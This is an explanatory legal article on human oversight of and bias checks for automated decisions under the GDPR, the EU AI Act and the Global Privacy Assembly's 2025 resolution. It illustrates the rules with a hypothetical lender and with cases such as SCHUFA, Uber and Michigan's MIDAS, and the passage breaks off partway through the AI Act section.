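# Human oversight and bias checks for automated decisions: what data protection and AI laws require

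## Automated decisions and why the law asks for a person

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or substantially shapes. Lenders use such software to grant or refuse credit, employers use it to screen job applicants, and welfare agencies use it to award or stop benefits. The software may follow fixed rules or learn from data. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions use personal data, covers both kinds. Many countries now require that a person be able to oversee, review or overturn automated decisions, and laws against discrimination also apply to them.

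### From data to decision

A scoring system takes in facts about a person, which for a loan might be income, existing debts and past missed payments. A model turns them into one number, the score, which here estimates how likely the applicant is to fail to repay. Lawyers call this profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Developers usually build the model by fitting it to the records of earlier borrowers, so the score reflects how people with similar records behaved. The software then compares the score with a threshold, and the result triggers an action, such as an offer or a letter of refusal.

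The lender's managers choose the threshold by weighing the interest they lose on good customers they turn away against the money they lose on bad ones they accept. Moving it changes the number of refusals even if the applicants and the model stay the same. Mistakes can enter at any of the four steps: the file may hold the wrong income, the model may be inaccurate for people with unusual careers, the threshold may be too strict, or the refusal may go out even though an employee had marked the file for review.

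A hypothetical lender gets 10,000 applications a month, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. These might be two ethnic groups, or men and women. The lender's model refuses 2,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. Its five reviewers have 600 working hours a month between them.

These figures do not show whether any refusal was wrong or unlawful, or how far the lender has automated its decisions. The extent of automation depends on what happens between the score and the letter.

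If software sends a refusal itself, the decision is automated. Michigan's unemployment agency ran such a system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MIDAS). *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how, without human involvement, MIDAS flagged claimants for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, charged those who failed to answer, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

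A system recommends when it proposes an answer and an official makes the decision. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they often followed the tool. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it decided alone when staff rely this heavily on its recommendations. This is practical advice and does not settle what legally counts as an automated decision.

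Other software only selects cases for a person to judge for themselves, for example by marking mammograms that a radiologist should look at closely. This also determines which cases get no close look, and an error among those can go unnoticed.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose clarifying these labels by asking what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a "gate" if no decision is made without them, and a "switch" if the decision goes ahead but they could have stopped or changed it. At the lender, a reviewer who must sign every refusal is a gate, even if she signs without reading, while a supervisor who watches the day's refusals and can halt them is a switch. Baum and Laux reserve the term oversight for switches who have the preparation and the means to step in. They exclude gates because someone who must act for the process to run is part of what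 needs watching. In their view, a well-prepared switch can protect people better than a gate who approves everything.

Regulators use "oversight" more loosely than Baum and Laux do. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025), agreed by privacy regulators from around the world, lists three jobs that an overseer may have: to assess a decision the system has made, to accept, reject or modify its recommendation, or to treat its output as one input among many. Someone doing the third job is usually a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. The looser usage matches how organisations staff the work, but it makes it easier to mistake signing off on decisions for supervising the system.

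### Who is responsible for what

If the lender bought its model from a software company, that company is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. The lender is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own decisions. Both terms come from the EU's AI Act of 2024. Data protection law is older and uses the term controller for the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. The lender is also the controller, and it would be the provider too if it had built the model in-house. A data protection authority is the independent public body that enforces a data protection law. The five reviewers are overseers, because the lender has given them the task of checking, changing or stopping the system's decisions.

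Human review is one part of human oversight. The Global Privacy Assembly uses "human oversight" for supervision throughout the decision process. Human review comes after a decision, when someone re-examines it and the affected person can put their case. At the lender, oversight includes having someone check refusals before the letters go out, while review happens when an applicant complains, sends in a corrected payslip and gets a second look. A lender that offered only review would rely on refused applicants to find its mistakes. The EDPS concentrates on supervision while the system is running, because a person can still step in before the decision takes effect.

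### From the French act of 1978 to the GDPR

Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, traces the legal rule to France. The final text of the French data protection act, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from using an automated profile of a person as a basis for any decision that involved judging that person's conduct. Public bodies and private organisations could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision of that sort. The next article gave everyone a right to know and contest the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

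The act also created the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), an independent authority of seventeen members who took instructions from no one. The CNIL's *1er rapport annuel 1978-1980* records that the act became Law 78-17 of 6 January 1978.

Few countries followed, and Bygrave counts less than a handful with a similar provision before 1995. The European Union changed this, at first for reasons of trade. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) recount in *The European Union general data protection regulation* that by 1990 the European Commission worried that member states' differing rules on personal data would hinder trade between them. It proposed a common directive, which took five years to negotiate.

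Article 15 of the 1995 directive obliged each member state to give people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. By Bygrave's analysis four conditions had to hold together:

- someone, or something, had to make a decision;
- the decision had to have legal effects for the person or affect them significantly;
- it had to rest solely on automated data processing;
- the data had to serve to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct.

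The Commission gave two reasons while the text was in draft, and Bygrave quotes both. In 1990 it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. They lose the chance to take part when a powerful institution judges them only by their "data shadow". In 1992 it added that a computer's output looks objective, so an official who receives it may give it too much weight, a tendency now known as automation bias, and give up responsibility for the decision. The Commission also accepted that a lender might approve loans on a score alone, but suggested that an applicant with a bad score should get no final answer until a person had studied the case.

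Article 15 was weaker than it looks. A member state could comply by letting people object, in which case automated decisions went ahead for everyone who did not. On Bygrave's reading, even a successful objection only required the controller to look critically at the criteria behind the decision, and the controller could then leave them unchanged. The article also applied only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, that would cover no decisions, because people write the programs. Bygrave proposed asking whether any person had exercised real influence on the outcome. Under this test, a decision still counts as solely automated if an official signs what the computer produced without actively assessing it.

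The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive and has applied since 25 May 2018. Hoofnagle and colleagues describe it as an extension of the older rules with much heavier penalties; companies had widely ignored those rules because fines were low. They also find in it a clear preference for keeping people involved in decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR builds on Article 15 of the directive and restricts solely automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect.

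Article 22 thus kept the form of the French rule for public bodies and companies, which forbids decisions with too little human involvement without defining how much is enough. Baum and Laux see a break with that tradition in Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. A person's presence in the decision process can satisfy the wording of Article 22, but Article 14 requires that the person be able to do the job. The difference matters for the lender because it could put a reviewer's name on every refusal without changing any outcome.

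### What the person is there to do

Whether a reviewer can do the job depends on what the job is, and legislators seldom specify it. Crootof and colleagues identify nine possible reasons for putting a human into an automated process. Some, such as slowing the process down or preserving jobs, have nothing to do with better decisions. They argue that nobody can tell whether adding a person has worked unless the purpose is clear. Suppose the lender's reviewers telephoned every refused applicant, listened patiently and then confirmed every refusal, including the mistaken ones. They would have done well at giving applicants a hearing but failed completely at correcting mistakes. Five reasons matter most for the laws on automated decisions.

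The most straightforward reason to involve a person is to catch errors. In Michigan, the usual example, an audit found that 93% of the fraud findings MIDAS made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those where a human reviewer took part. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud. The gap is large, but the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest, and a 44% error rate is still high. Reviewers also get tired and bored and have prejudices of their own, so a badly designed combination of software and reviewers can make more mistakes than either would alone. The test is whether the two together make fewer mistakes than the software alone. For bias, the test has to compare whole groups, because a reviewer who opens one file at a time cannot see that a model treats one group worse than another.

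**Discretion in unusual cases.** A system can apply its rule correctly and still reach the wrong result for the person concerned. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, but a doctor who knows the patient can correct for it. Average accuracy is a poor measure here because unusual cases are too few to affect it much. A better test is to check whether the decisions in those cases fitted the facts that the model lacked. But every individual differs in some way, and reviewers who adjust every case give up the main advantage of a fixed rule, which is that similar people get similar answers.

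Human review can give people **a chance to be heard**, which was the Commission's concern in 1990 and the aim of the French right to contest an automated result. An applicant who learns the reasons for a refusal can decide whether to accept it or how to fight it. Review serves this purpose if she gets reasons she can use and reaches someone with the power to change the decision, even if the refusal stands. It can also be a sham, because people may accept a decision more readily when a human delivers it, however poor the explanation. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which the perceived legitimacy of a legal decision fell as the involvement of AI rose. The source of the data had a far larger effect, which suggests that adding a person would not by itself remove people's distrust.

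**Dignity.** In the strong version of this argument, letting a machine decide an important matter treats a person as an object, however accurate the machine is. The only test is therefore whether a human made the decision. Bygrave thought that the insult of being judged by a machine might, in some circumstances, amount to a significant effect under Article 15. Others, including the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, reject the strong version. Zarsky, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, calls it "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic". Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more palatable, in which a person protects dignity by doing something useful, such as taking account of individual circumstances or hearing an objection. That version is easier to apply, but it has no separate test, so the human's role has to be judged by the tests for the other reasons.

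**Accountability.** Some legislators want a person in the process so that an organisation cannot blame the computer. It is fair to hold that person responsible only if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Otherwise, they merely absorb the blame. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The crew had lost track of which station was steering, partly because the display showed it in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system across its destroyers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues against such scapegoating because failures in human-in-the-loop arrangements are often outside the person's control. It says the law should assign responsibility according to how effective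 each arrangement allows the person to be. For the lender, that means looking at the 600 hours and what its managers expect the reviewers to do in them before blaming a reviewer for a bad refusal.

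## What the world's privacy regulators agreed in 2025

In September 2025, privacy regulators meeting in Seoul agreed on what a person overseeing automated decisions needs in order to do the job. Their resolution isn't binding, but it matters to deployers because the same regulators enforce data protection laws and are likely to ask about what it covers.

### The Assembly and its resolutions

The Global Privacy Assembly is the yearly meeting of the world's data protection authorities. More than 140 authorities from over 90 countries belong to it, according to *GPA 2025* (2025), an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank. Some members cover a province or an island, such as Ontario or Guernsey. Seven members sit on an executive committee, the Korean journalist 방 (2026) reports in *개보위, 글로벌 프라이버시 리더십 발휘*.

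The Assembly is a forum and makes no law, so a lender that ignores a resolution faces no penalty under it, and a refused applicant cannot sue on it. *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (Guernsey Press, 2026) fairly describes the resolutions as helping to set international standards. They can influence how an authority interprets a vague word such as "meaningful" in its own law, but the authority must still decide the case under that law.

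Canada's privacy commissioner submitted the oversight resolution on behalf of the Assembly's working group on AI. Thirteen authorities co-sponsored it: those of Argentina, Belgium, Bulgaria, France, Guernsey, Hong Kong, Ireland, the Isle of Man, South Korea and Switzerland, two Canadian provinces (British Columbia and Ontario), and the EDPS. The US Federal Trade Commission, which belongs to the working group, abstained. The Future of Privacy Forum found no other abstention in the public documents. The text gives no reason for the Commission's abstention. The Commission also abstained on a resolution about AI training data at the same meeting, so its abstention here doesn't show that it objected to human oversight in particular.

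The regulators had been working towards this text for seven years. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolutions* lists a Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence from Brussels in 2018. In it, the regulators set up the working group and asked for enough information about AI systems "to enable overall human control". In a 2020 resolution on accountability, they urged organisations to consider naming a person who would hear concerns about automated decisions and could trigger human intervention. In 2023, in Bermuda, they turned to employment. They wanted workers to be able to obtain a recorded, meaningful human review of decisions about them, and training for the people who use or oversee the tools. The working group then took on the question of what makes human involvement "meaningful".

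### From review to oversight

According to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), work on the resolution began under the heading "Human review of AI systems". The final resolution covers oversight of the whole process, of which review is one part.

The Global Privacy Assembly wants people to be able to ask for a timely review of automated decisions that may significantly affect their fundamental rights. They can ask only if they know that the organisation used an automated system, so the regulators treat openness about its use as a precondition. How much oversight a decision needs depends on its context and possible effects. The regulators expect more oversight when a system uses criminal records or special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin.

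The resolution also connects oversight to the binding laws that give people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. The Assembly counts a decision as fully automated if it lacks "sufficient and meaningful human oversight". Bygrave's test for the 1995 directive required only that a person had real influence on the outcome. The Assembly's wording is more demanding because it ties sufficient oversight to the affected person's rights to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. An authority that took this approach could treat the lender's refusals as fully automated even though a reviewer signs each one.

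### Six considerations

The Global Privacy Assembly's resolution lists six considerations that may affect whether oversight is meaningful: agency, clarity of role, knowledge and expertise, resources, timing and effectiveness, and evaluation and accountability. "Some or all" may matter in a given case, and the resolution does not set a minimum standard or give any of them more weight. It also does not specify what evidence a deployer should keep, so the lender would have to work that out from the wording.

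Agency means that the overseer has effective control, can act independently and feels able to do so without fear of repercussions. The regulators suggest a whistle-blowing procedure as one way to support this. The lender could show that a reviewer can stop a refusal without a manager's consent, then trace a batch of overrides to the letters that applicants received. It would also need to show that reviewers who override often are not penalised in pay or promotion. A low override rate proves little, since it could result from an accurate model or from a manager who dislikes overrides.

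Clarity of role means that each reviewer knows whether she is checking the system's answer or reaching her own with its help. A written job description is the obvious evidence, but an inspector might learn more by asking the five reviewers separately what their job is. If the lender instructs them in a manual to weigh the score against everything else in the file, but gives them a screen with only the score and a button marked "confirm", it has set up a different job from the one it described.

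Reviewers need knowledge and expertise in both the subject and the system. They need to know enough about lending to judge whether a refusal is accurate and appropriate and how it may affect the applicant. They also need to know where the model tends to fail and how automation bias might affect them. Certificates of attendance are weak evidence of this knowledge. Better evidence would be that reviewers can name the kinds of applicant for whom the score is unreliable, such as people with unusual careers. They can do that only if the lender has identified those applicants and told them.

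The resources the regulators ask for are sufficient time, a reasonable workload, data the overseer can interpret, and colleagues or experts to consult. The lender's model refuses 3,000 applicants a month, and its reviewers have 600 hours to check those refusals, or 12 minutes per refusal if they do nothing else. If they had to check all 10,000 decisions, they would have less than four minutes for each. The Assembly sets no minimum time, so the lender would have to show how long a proper check takes and that its staff have that long.

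Overseers should also have information about the training data and the logic of the decision. A lender that bought its model would have to get this information from the provider, preferably before signing the contract. Where appropriate, a reviewer may need to ask the applicant questions. The regulators also say that overseers should see all the information relevant to the decision, but no personal data beyond that.

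The regulators say oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can get recourse only after they have felt the effects of the decision. Michigan's MIDAS, which took people's money with no human check, would fail this test. The lender would need logs showing that a reviewer finished her check before the refusal went out, and that the software held the letter until then. Those logs would not prove that she did the check well.

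The last consideration is that an organisation should judge its overseers on whether they carried out the task diligently, not on the outcome of the decision. The organisation remains accountable for the decision whatever they do. The lender could produce its appraisal forms to show that it sets no targets for confirmed refusals or overrides. Diligence is harder to measure than counts of confirmations or overrides, and time spent on a file is a poor proxy because a reviewer can leave the file open without reading it.

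### Eight measures

The Global Privacy Assembly adds eight measures that organisations can take to make sure that meaningful oversight is happening.

| Measure | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the intention and value of oversight | Tells overseers what knowledge to draw on, such as expertise in the field or general life experience, partly to counter automation bias |
| Training | Trains overseers before they start, and regularly afterwards, to spot bias against the people affected and bias in their own judgement |
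| Design of the oversight process | Presents information in a usable way, involves overseers in the design, improves it with experience, and checks for anchoring (undue influence from, for example, the first figure a person sees) |
| Escalation | Gives overseers a route for passing on difficult cases; may also have the system flag decisions above a set level of risk, so that a person must step in before anything happens |
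| Documentation | Has overseers record their decisions, especially when they reject the system's output |
| Assessments | Describes the nature and extent of oversight in its impact assessments |
| Evaluation and testing of the process | Tests regularly whether oversight works, for example by "secret shopping", which means slipping in wrong decisions to see whether overseers catch them |
| Evaluation of outcomes | Looks for patterns in the decisions that overseers reject and in the errors that get past them |

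The regulators cite no experiments to support any item on the list. An organisation could complete most of it on paper without its reviewers catching any mistakes. Only testing and the evaluation of outcomes would reveal that failure, so records of these are the first to ask for when judging another organisation's arrangements.

Evaluating outcomes can also reveal bias that no reviewer would notice from single files. Suppose the lender's reviewers overturn 40 of the 2,000 refusals in group A (2%) and 60 of the 1,000 in group B (6%). The model may be making more mistakes about group B, or the reviewers may be more lenient with that group or more suspicious of its refusals. The Assembly acknowledges that such patterns can point to a fault in the system or in the oversight. To find out which, the lender would need someone to re-examine a sample of files from both groups, including refusals that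 the reviewers confirmed.

The resolution does not discuss how documentation can discourage reviewers from overturning decisions. The regulators most want records of cases where overseers reject the system's decision, so that organisations can find recurring errors in the system and bias that the overseers introduce. But if a reviewer must write a paragraph to overturn a refusal and only click to confirm one, confirming is easier, particularly with 12 minutes per file. The lender could reduce the problem by asking for a short reason for either decision.

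Secret shopping is also hard to reconcile with the rule that organisations should judge overseers on diligence, because a reviewer may read a file carefully and still miss the planted error. The Assembly presents the test as a check on the process, which suggests that the lender should respond to poor results by changing workloads, screens or training before it considers disciplining anyone. However, the resolution does not rule out using the results in appraisals.

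### What oversight cannot do

The Global Privacy Assembly warns that human oversight is not an adequate remedy for an AI system that is badly designed, misapplied or fundamentally flawed. An organisation first has to decide whether AI suits the task, and then whether its chosen system will work for that task. In Michigan, 44% of the fraud findings that involved a human reviewer were still wrong. If the lender's model could not tell good self-employed borrowers from bad ones, its reviewers would have to make those decisions from scratch, which the 12 minutes allotted for review were not meant to cover.

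The regulators also accept that meaningful oversight may sometimes be impossible because a process makes too many decisions, or makes them too fast, for anyone to monitor each one. They say organisations should then consider alternatives, such as analysing samples to check whether the process performs as expected.

Sampling protects people much less than checking every case. Suppose 60 of the lender's 3,000 refusals are wrong and its staff check a random 150. On average, the sample would include three of the 60, and the other 57 applicants would stay refused. There is about a 5% chance that it would include none. The lender can use a sample to estimate roughly how well its process works, and a bad result should prompt it to look further.

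This exception is easy to abuse, since the organisation itself chooses how many decisions to automate and how fast to send them out. The lender could hardly rely on it, because it has time to look at every refusal and can hold a letter for a day. The Assembly itself says that an organisation that relies on sampling might lack meaningful oversight of individual decisions. Those decisions could then count as fully automated under the laws that restrict such decisions.

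### Training data, bias and opacity

If reviewers cannot repair a flawed system, its developers have to prevent the flaws, many of which come from the data. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025), which Australia's regulator sponsored with fifteen co-sponsors, covers the use of personal data to train AI models. Most of it concerns whether developers may use the data at all. On bias, the regulators ask developers to use datasets that are accurate, complete and representative of the purpose, to assess them carefully for unwanted bias, and to test the accuracy of the model's outputs. The resolution refers to the 2023 employment resolution, in which the regulators addressed both direct and indirect discrimination and asked for training data that fits the context of use and stays up to date.

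Representative data would not be enough to prevent bias in the lender's decisions. The oversight resolution warns that automated decisions can repeat past biases or assume that past conditions still hold. Suppose the lender once charged group B higher interest, which caused more of those borrowers to default. A model fitted to a complete and accurate record of those loans would still score group B as riskier today. Neither resolution specifies how to measure this effect or how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

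The training resolution is less useful on opacity, which means that overseers or affected people cannot tell why a system gave its output. Its transparency principle covers the kinds of data, their sources, how long organisations keep them and who receives them. An applicant could learn from this what went into the model but not why she was refused. The Global Privacy Assembly's oversight resolution addresses opacity more directly, calling for systems whose decisions overseers and affected people can understand without technical expertise.

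Twenty authorities also signed a statement on AI and data governance in Seoul, separately from the Assembly's resolutions. The CNIL's *Joint Statement on Trustworthy Data Governance for AI* (2025) recounts that the regulators of Australia, South Korea, the UK, France and Ireland had signed it first, in Paris that February. It names discrimination and bias among the risks of AI. The signatories commit themselves to:

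- clarifying the legal grounds for using data in AI;
- sharing information and establishing security measures;
- monitoring AI's technical and social effects;
- encouraging innovation while reducing legal uncertainty;
- cooperating with other regulators, such as competition authorities.

These are promises about the regulators' own work, and they give a deployer no test for bias and no standard for an overseer.

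### What the regulators promised, and what followed

The oversight resolution ends with four commitments. The Global Privacy Assembly resolved to:

1. promote a common understanding of meaningful human oversight, including the six considerations;
2. urge organisations to designate overseers with the necessary competence, training and resources, who understand the system's limits and possible biases, and to adopt interfaces and tools that make oversight possible;
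3. share knowledge through the working group and develop resources that help authorities promote these practices;
4. keep promoting technologies and processes that make AI systems easier to explain.

Only the second is addressed to organisations, and its wording seems to have softened during drafting. In July 2025 the Global Privacy Assembly's working group described a draft that urged organisations to designate "only" overseers with the necessary competence. The adopted text drops that word but adds that overseers should know the context of the decision.

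The third commitment is the most likely to produce something a deployer could use, such as a checklist or worked examples. It is unclear whether the working group has issued any such resource. The plan it outlined in July 2025, before the resolution passed, contained none. That plan did include two studies carried over from the previous one, neither of which had an authority to lead it. The first was on how well members can audit AI systems. The second was on discrimination in insurance pricing and might lead to an agreed position on the use of sensitive data. The group also intended to keep a list of members' AI guidelines and update it twice a year.

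The Assembly met again in Brussels from 16 to 19 November 2026. The CNIL's *AI and Education* lists the resolutions the Assembly adopted on AI in education, agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), privacy-enhancing technologies, data protection in the fight against money laundering, and the exchange of best practice. None is mainly about human oversight, but the education resolution makes automated decision-making one of its eleven principles. A school that uses software to make decisions about pupils should therefore read it alongside the 2025 text. The CNIL reports no change to the six considerations.

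## Finding out whether European Union law applies and what it requires

Two EU laws deal directly with automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies and restricts decisions made by software alone. The AI Act requires human oversight of certain AI systems, regardless of how much people already take part in the decisions. Those duties begin in December 2027. An organisation can fall under one law, both or neither, so it has to check each separately.

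EU law often applies to organisations based outside the EU. The GDPR covers organisations established in the EU, and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The AI Act covers providers that put systems on the EU market, deployers in the EU, and companies abroad whose systems produce output used in the EU. A separate directive covers police decisions about suspects and has its own rule on solely automated decisions.

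### Is there a decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the EU, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, set out these conditions in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). If any condition is missing, Article 22 does not apply, but the rest of the GDPR still does.

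SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates credit scores and supplies them to lenders. After a lender rejected a loan applicant based on SCHUFA's information, the applicant asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since the lender chose whether to grant the loan.

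The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

The judges wanted to close a gap that would arise if the score counted only as preparation for someone else's decision. The agency, the only company that knew how the score was produced, would then have no obligations to the applicant under Article 22. The lender would have to explain the logic to the applicant without having that information.

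The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. The 1995 directive had let member states protect only the people who objected.

The Court did not define "draws strongly". It gave no percentage, and it did not discuss a bank that uses the score as one of several serious considerations. National courts and data protection authorities will have to decide from the facts whether a lender draws strongly on a score. The obvious evidence is how often lenders depart from the score, and whether a bad score is enough for a refusal when everything else in the file is good.

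The hypothetical lender runs its own model, so one company is responsible for both the score and the refusal, and SCHUFA changes little for it. The ruling would matter much more if the lender bought its scores from an agency. Suppose the lender's reviewers overturn 100 of the 3,000 refusals in a month. The other 97% stand, and a court could well find that the lender draws strongly on the score. The agency would then be taking automated decisions, even if the reviewers had read every file carefully and agreed with an accurate model. Because the agency's legal position depends on how its customers use its scores, it would be wise to ask them.

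### Did a person really take part?

The GDPR does not define "solely" either. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in joint guidelines, last revised in 2018, that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's result without any influence on it, the decision is still solely automated. This is close to the test of real influence that Bygrave proposed for the 1995 directive.

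The Amsterdam Court of Appeal showed how demanding the test can be on 4 April 2023, when it ruled in cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some of the drivers' accounts because it suspected them of fraud. It argued that its software only flagged suspicious patterns, which a specialist team then investigated, and that two team members had to agree before an account was closed. The district court had accepted this as human involvement in 2021.

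The appeal judges found that Uber had failed to show that its staff's part in the decisions amounted to much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not explained the staff's qualifications or knowledge, and nobody from the team had spoken to the drivers concerned. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated.

The court found that Uber had not proved enough, not that its team never investigated anything. This fits the general rule in the GDPR that the controller must be able to demonstrate its compliance. A Dutch appeal judgment does not bind courts in other member states, but a company that relies on "two people check every case" now has good reason to expect questions about who those people are, what they look at and how often they disagree with the software.

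A reviewer's name on each refusal proves very little. The lender needs records, made at the time of the decision, showing which documents the reviewer opened, what she concluded, and what she changed and why. It also needs to show what training she has had. If it starts collecting this material only after a complaint, it will be in roughly Uber's position.

Human review after a decision does not affect whether Article 22 applies. If the lender's software refuses an applicant and a reviewer looks at the case only when the applicant complains, the refusal was solely automated. The later review is one of the safeguards the lender must provide because the decision was made that way.

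### Is the effect serious enough?

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal position, as when an agency stops a benefit or a company ends a contract. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. The preamble to the GDPR gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Under the authorities' guidelines, the answer depends on whether the decision seriously affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. In the authorities' view, most targeted advertising does not have such an effect, but an advertisement that exploits someone's money troubles might.

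Nobody disputes that losing an account and the income from it is significant. But the drivers in the Amsterdam cases also complained about how Uber's software allocated rides and set prices, and about the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles that Ola kept on them. Each of these decisions is small, and the district court had thought that Uber's matching of drivers to passengers did not affect drivers enough to fall under Article 22. The Court of Appeal disagreed and treated both ride allocation and pricing as decisions under that article. This seems right for people whose whole income depends on such decisions, but it means that a company cannot judge significance one decision at a time.

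Article 22 clearly covers the lender's refusals, since the preamble names them. It also covers the lender's 7,000 approvals a month, because it is not limited to unfavourable decisions and an approval leads to a contract, which is a legal effect. The 1995 directive made an allowance for contracts in which the applicant got what they asked for, but the GDPR does not. On the wording, a lender whose reviewers check only the refusals is still taking thousands of solely automated decisions and needs an exception for them. Approved applicants are unlikely to complain unless their interest rate is worse than they expected.

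### Does an exception apply?

If the three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless it fits one of three exceptions.

1. It is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller.
2. EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
3. The person has given explicit consent.

Lenders and employers mostly rely on the first exception, which requires the automated decision to be "necessary". On a strict reading, a solely automated decision on a loan application is never necessary, because a person could always make it given enough time. The authorities' guidelines are somewhat more lenient. Under them, automation is not necessary if there is an effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal, but an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may have no practical alternative to an automated first sift.

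The lender would struggle to use this exception for its refusals. It already employs enough reviewers to look at each one, so it can hardly argue that people cannot do the work. It has a stronger argument for approvals, because the same reviewers could not study all 10,000 applications properly. It is unclear how many applications make automation necessary, and the European Commission later set out to remove this uncertainty.

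Authorisation by law is mainly for public bodies, and for purposes such as detecting fraud and tax evasion. A statute that merely mentions scoring is not enough. The German court in the SCHUFA case doubted that the national provision on credit scores was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left that question for the German court to examine. Without a valid provision, the agency would breach the prohibition.

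Consent has to be freely given. An applicant who can get a loan only by agreeing to an automated decision has little real choice. The lender could rely on consent if it offered the same loans to people who preferred a human decision, without making them wait so long that nobody chose it. It would also have to deal with people who withdraw their consent, as anyone may.

Health data, ethnic origin and the other special categories narrow the options further. A solely automated decision may use them only with explicit consent or on the basis of a law that serves a substantial public interest, and then only with suitable safeguards. (Using such data to look for bias in a model raises separate questions.)

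### What safeguards follow?

A controller that relies on contract or consent must give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain the safeguards. Other parts of the GDPR entitle people to information about the logic involved, and the Court of Justice has since clarified what kind of explanation this requires.

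"Human intervention" after a decision must be as substantial as human involvement before it. A reviewer who only reruns the model in response to a complaint has not intervened. The guidelines expect the reviewer to have the authority and ability to change the result, and to assess all the relevant data thoroughly, including anything the applicant adds.

The GDPR also requires an impact assessment, a documented study of likely harms and safeguards, before an organisation starts systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This requirement is not limited to solely automated decisions, so the lender must carry out an assessment even if its reviewers are involved enough that Article 22 does not apply.

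If the lender has a capable reviewer check every refusal, Article 22 no longer applies, and applicants lose their right under it to have a person look again and to contest the outcome. This is usually a good exchange, because a check before the letter goes out reaches everyone. But some applicants will have facts that are missing from the file and may still want a second hearing, so the lender would do well to offer one anyway. If a court later decides that the reviewers' part was symbolic, the lender will at least have the safeguards in place, although it will still need an exception under Article 22.

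### Is the system high-risk under the AI Act?

The AI Act regulates AI systems as products. The strictest of its duties relevant here apply to high-risk systems, and a system can be high-risk in two ways.

One way an AI system can be high-risk is if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside body's approval under listed EU product safety laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and machinery. Software that marks mammograms for a radiologist would generally be high-risk for this reason.

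The other is through the Act's third annex, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The employment uses include filtering job applications and deciding on promotion or dismissal. The essential services uses include judging eligibility for public benefits, pricing life and health insurance, and evaluating a person's creditworthiness (except to detect financial fraud), which is what the lender's model does.

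A listed system can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, or prepares material for a human assessment. A tool that sorts incoming documents by type might qualify. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so the lender cannot claim it by arguing that its score only prepares material for a reviewer.

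Whether the AI Act applies also depends on whether the software counts as AI. According to the Act's preamble, software that only executes rules written by people does not, while a model that developers fitted to the records of past borrowers usually will. Article 22 of the GDPR does not make this distinction, so a welfare agency whose software stops payments under fixed, hand-written rules may have no duties under the AI Act and still be in breach of the GDPR.

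### What the provider builds and what the deployer does

Article 14 is addressed to the provider. It must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. How much the provider has to do depends on the risks, the context and how autonomously the system works. Some measures it builds into the system itself, and others it identifies for the deployer to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

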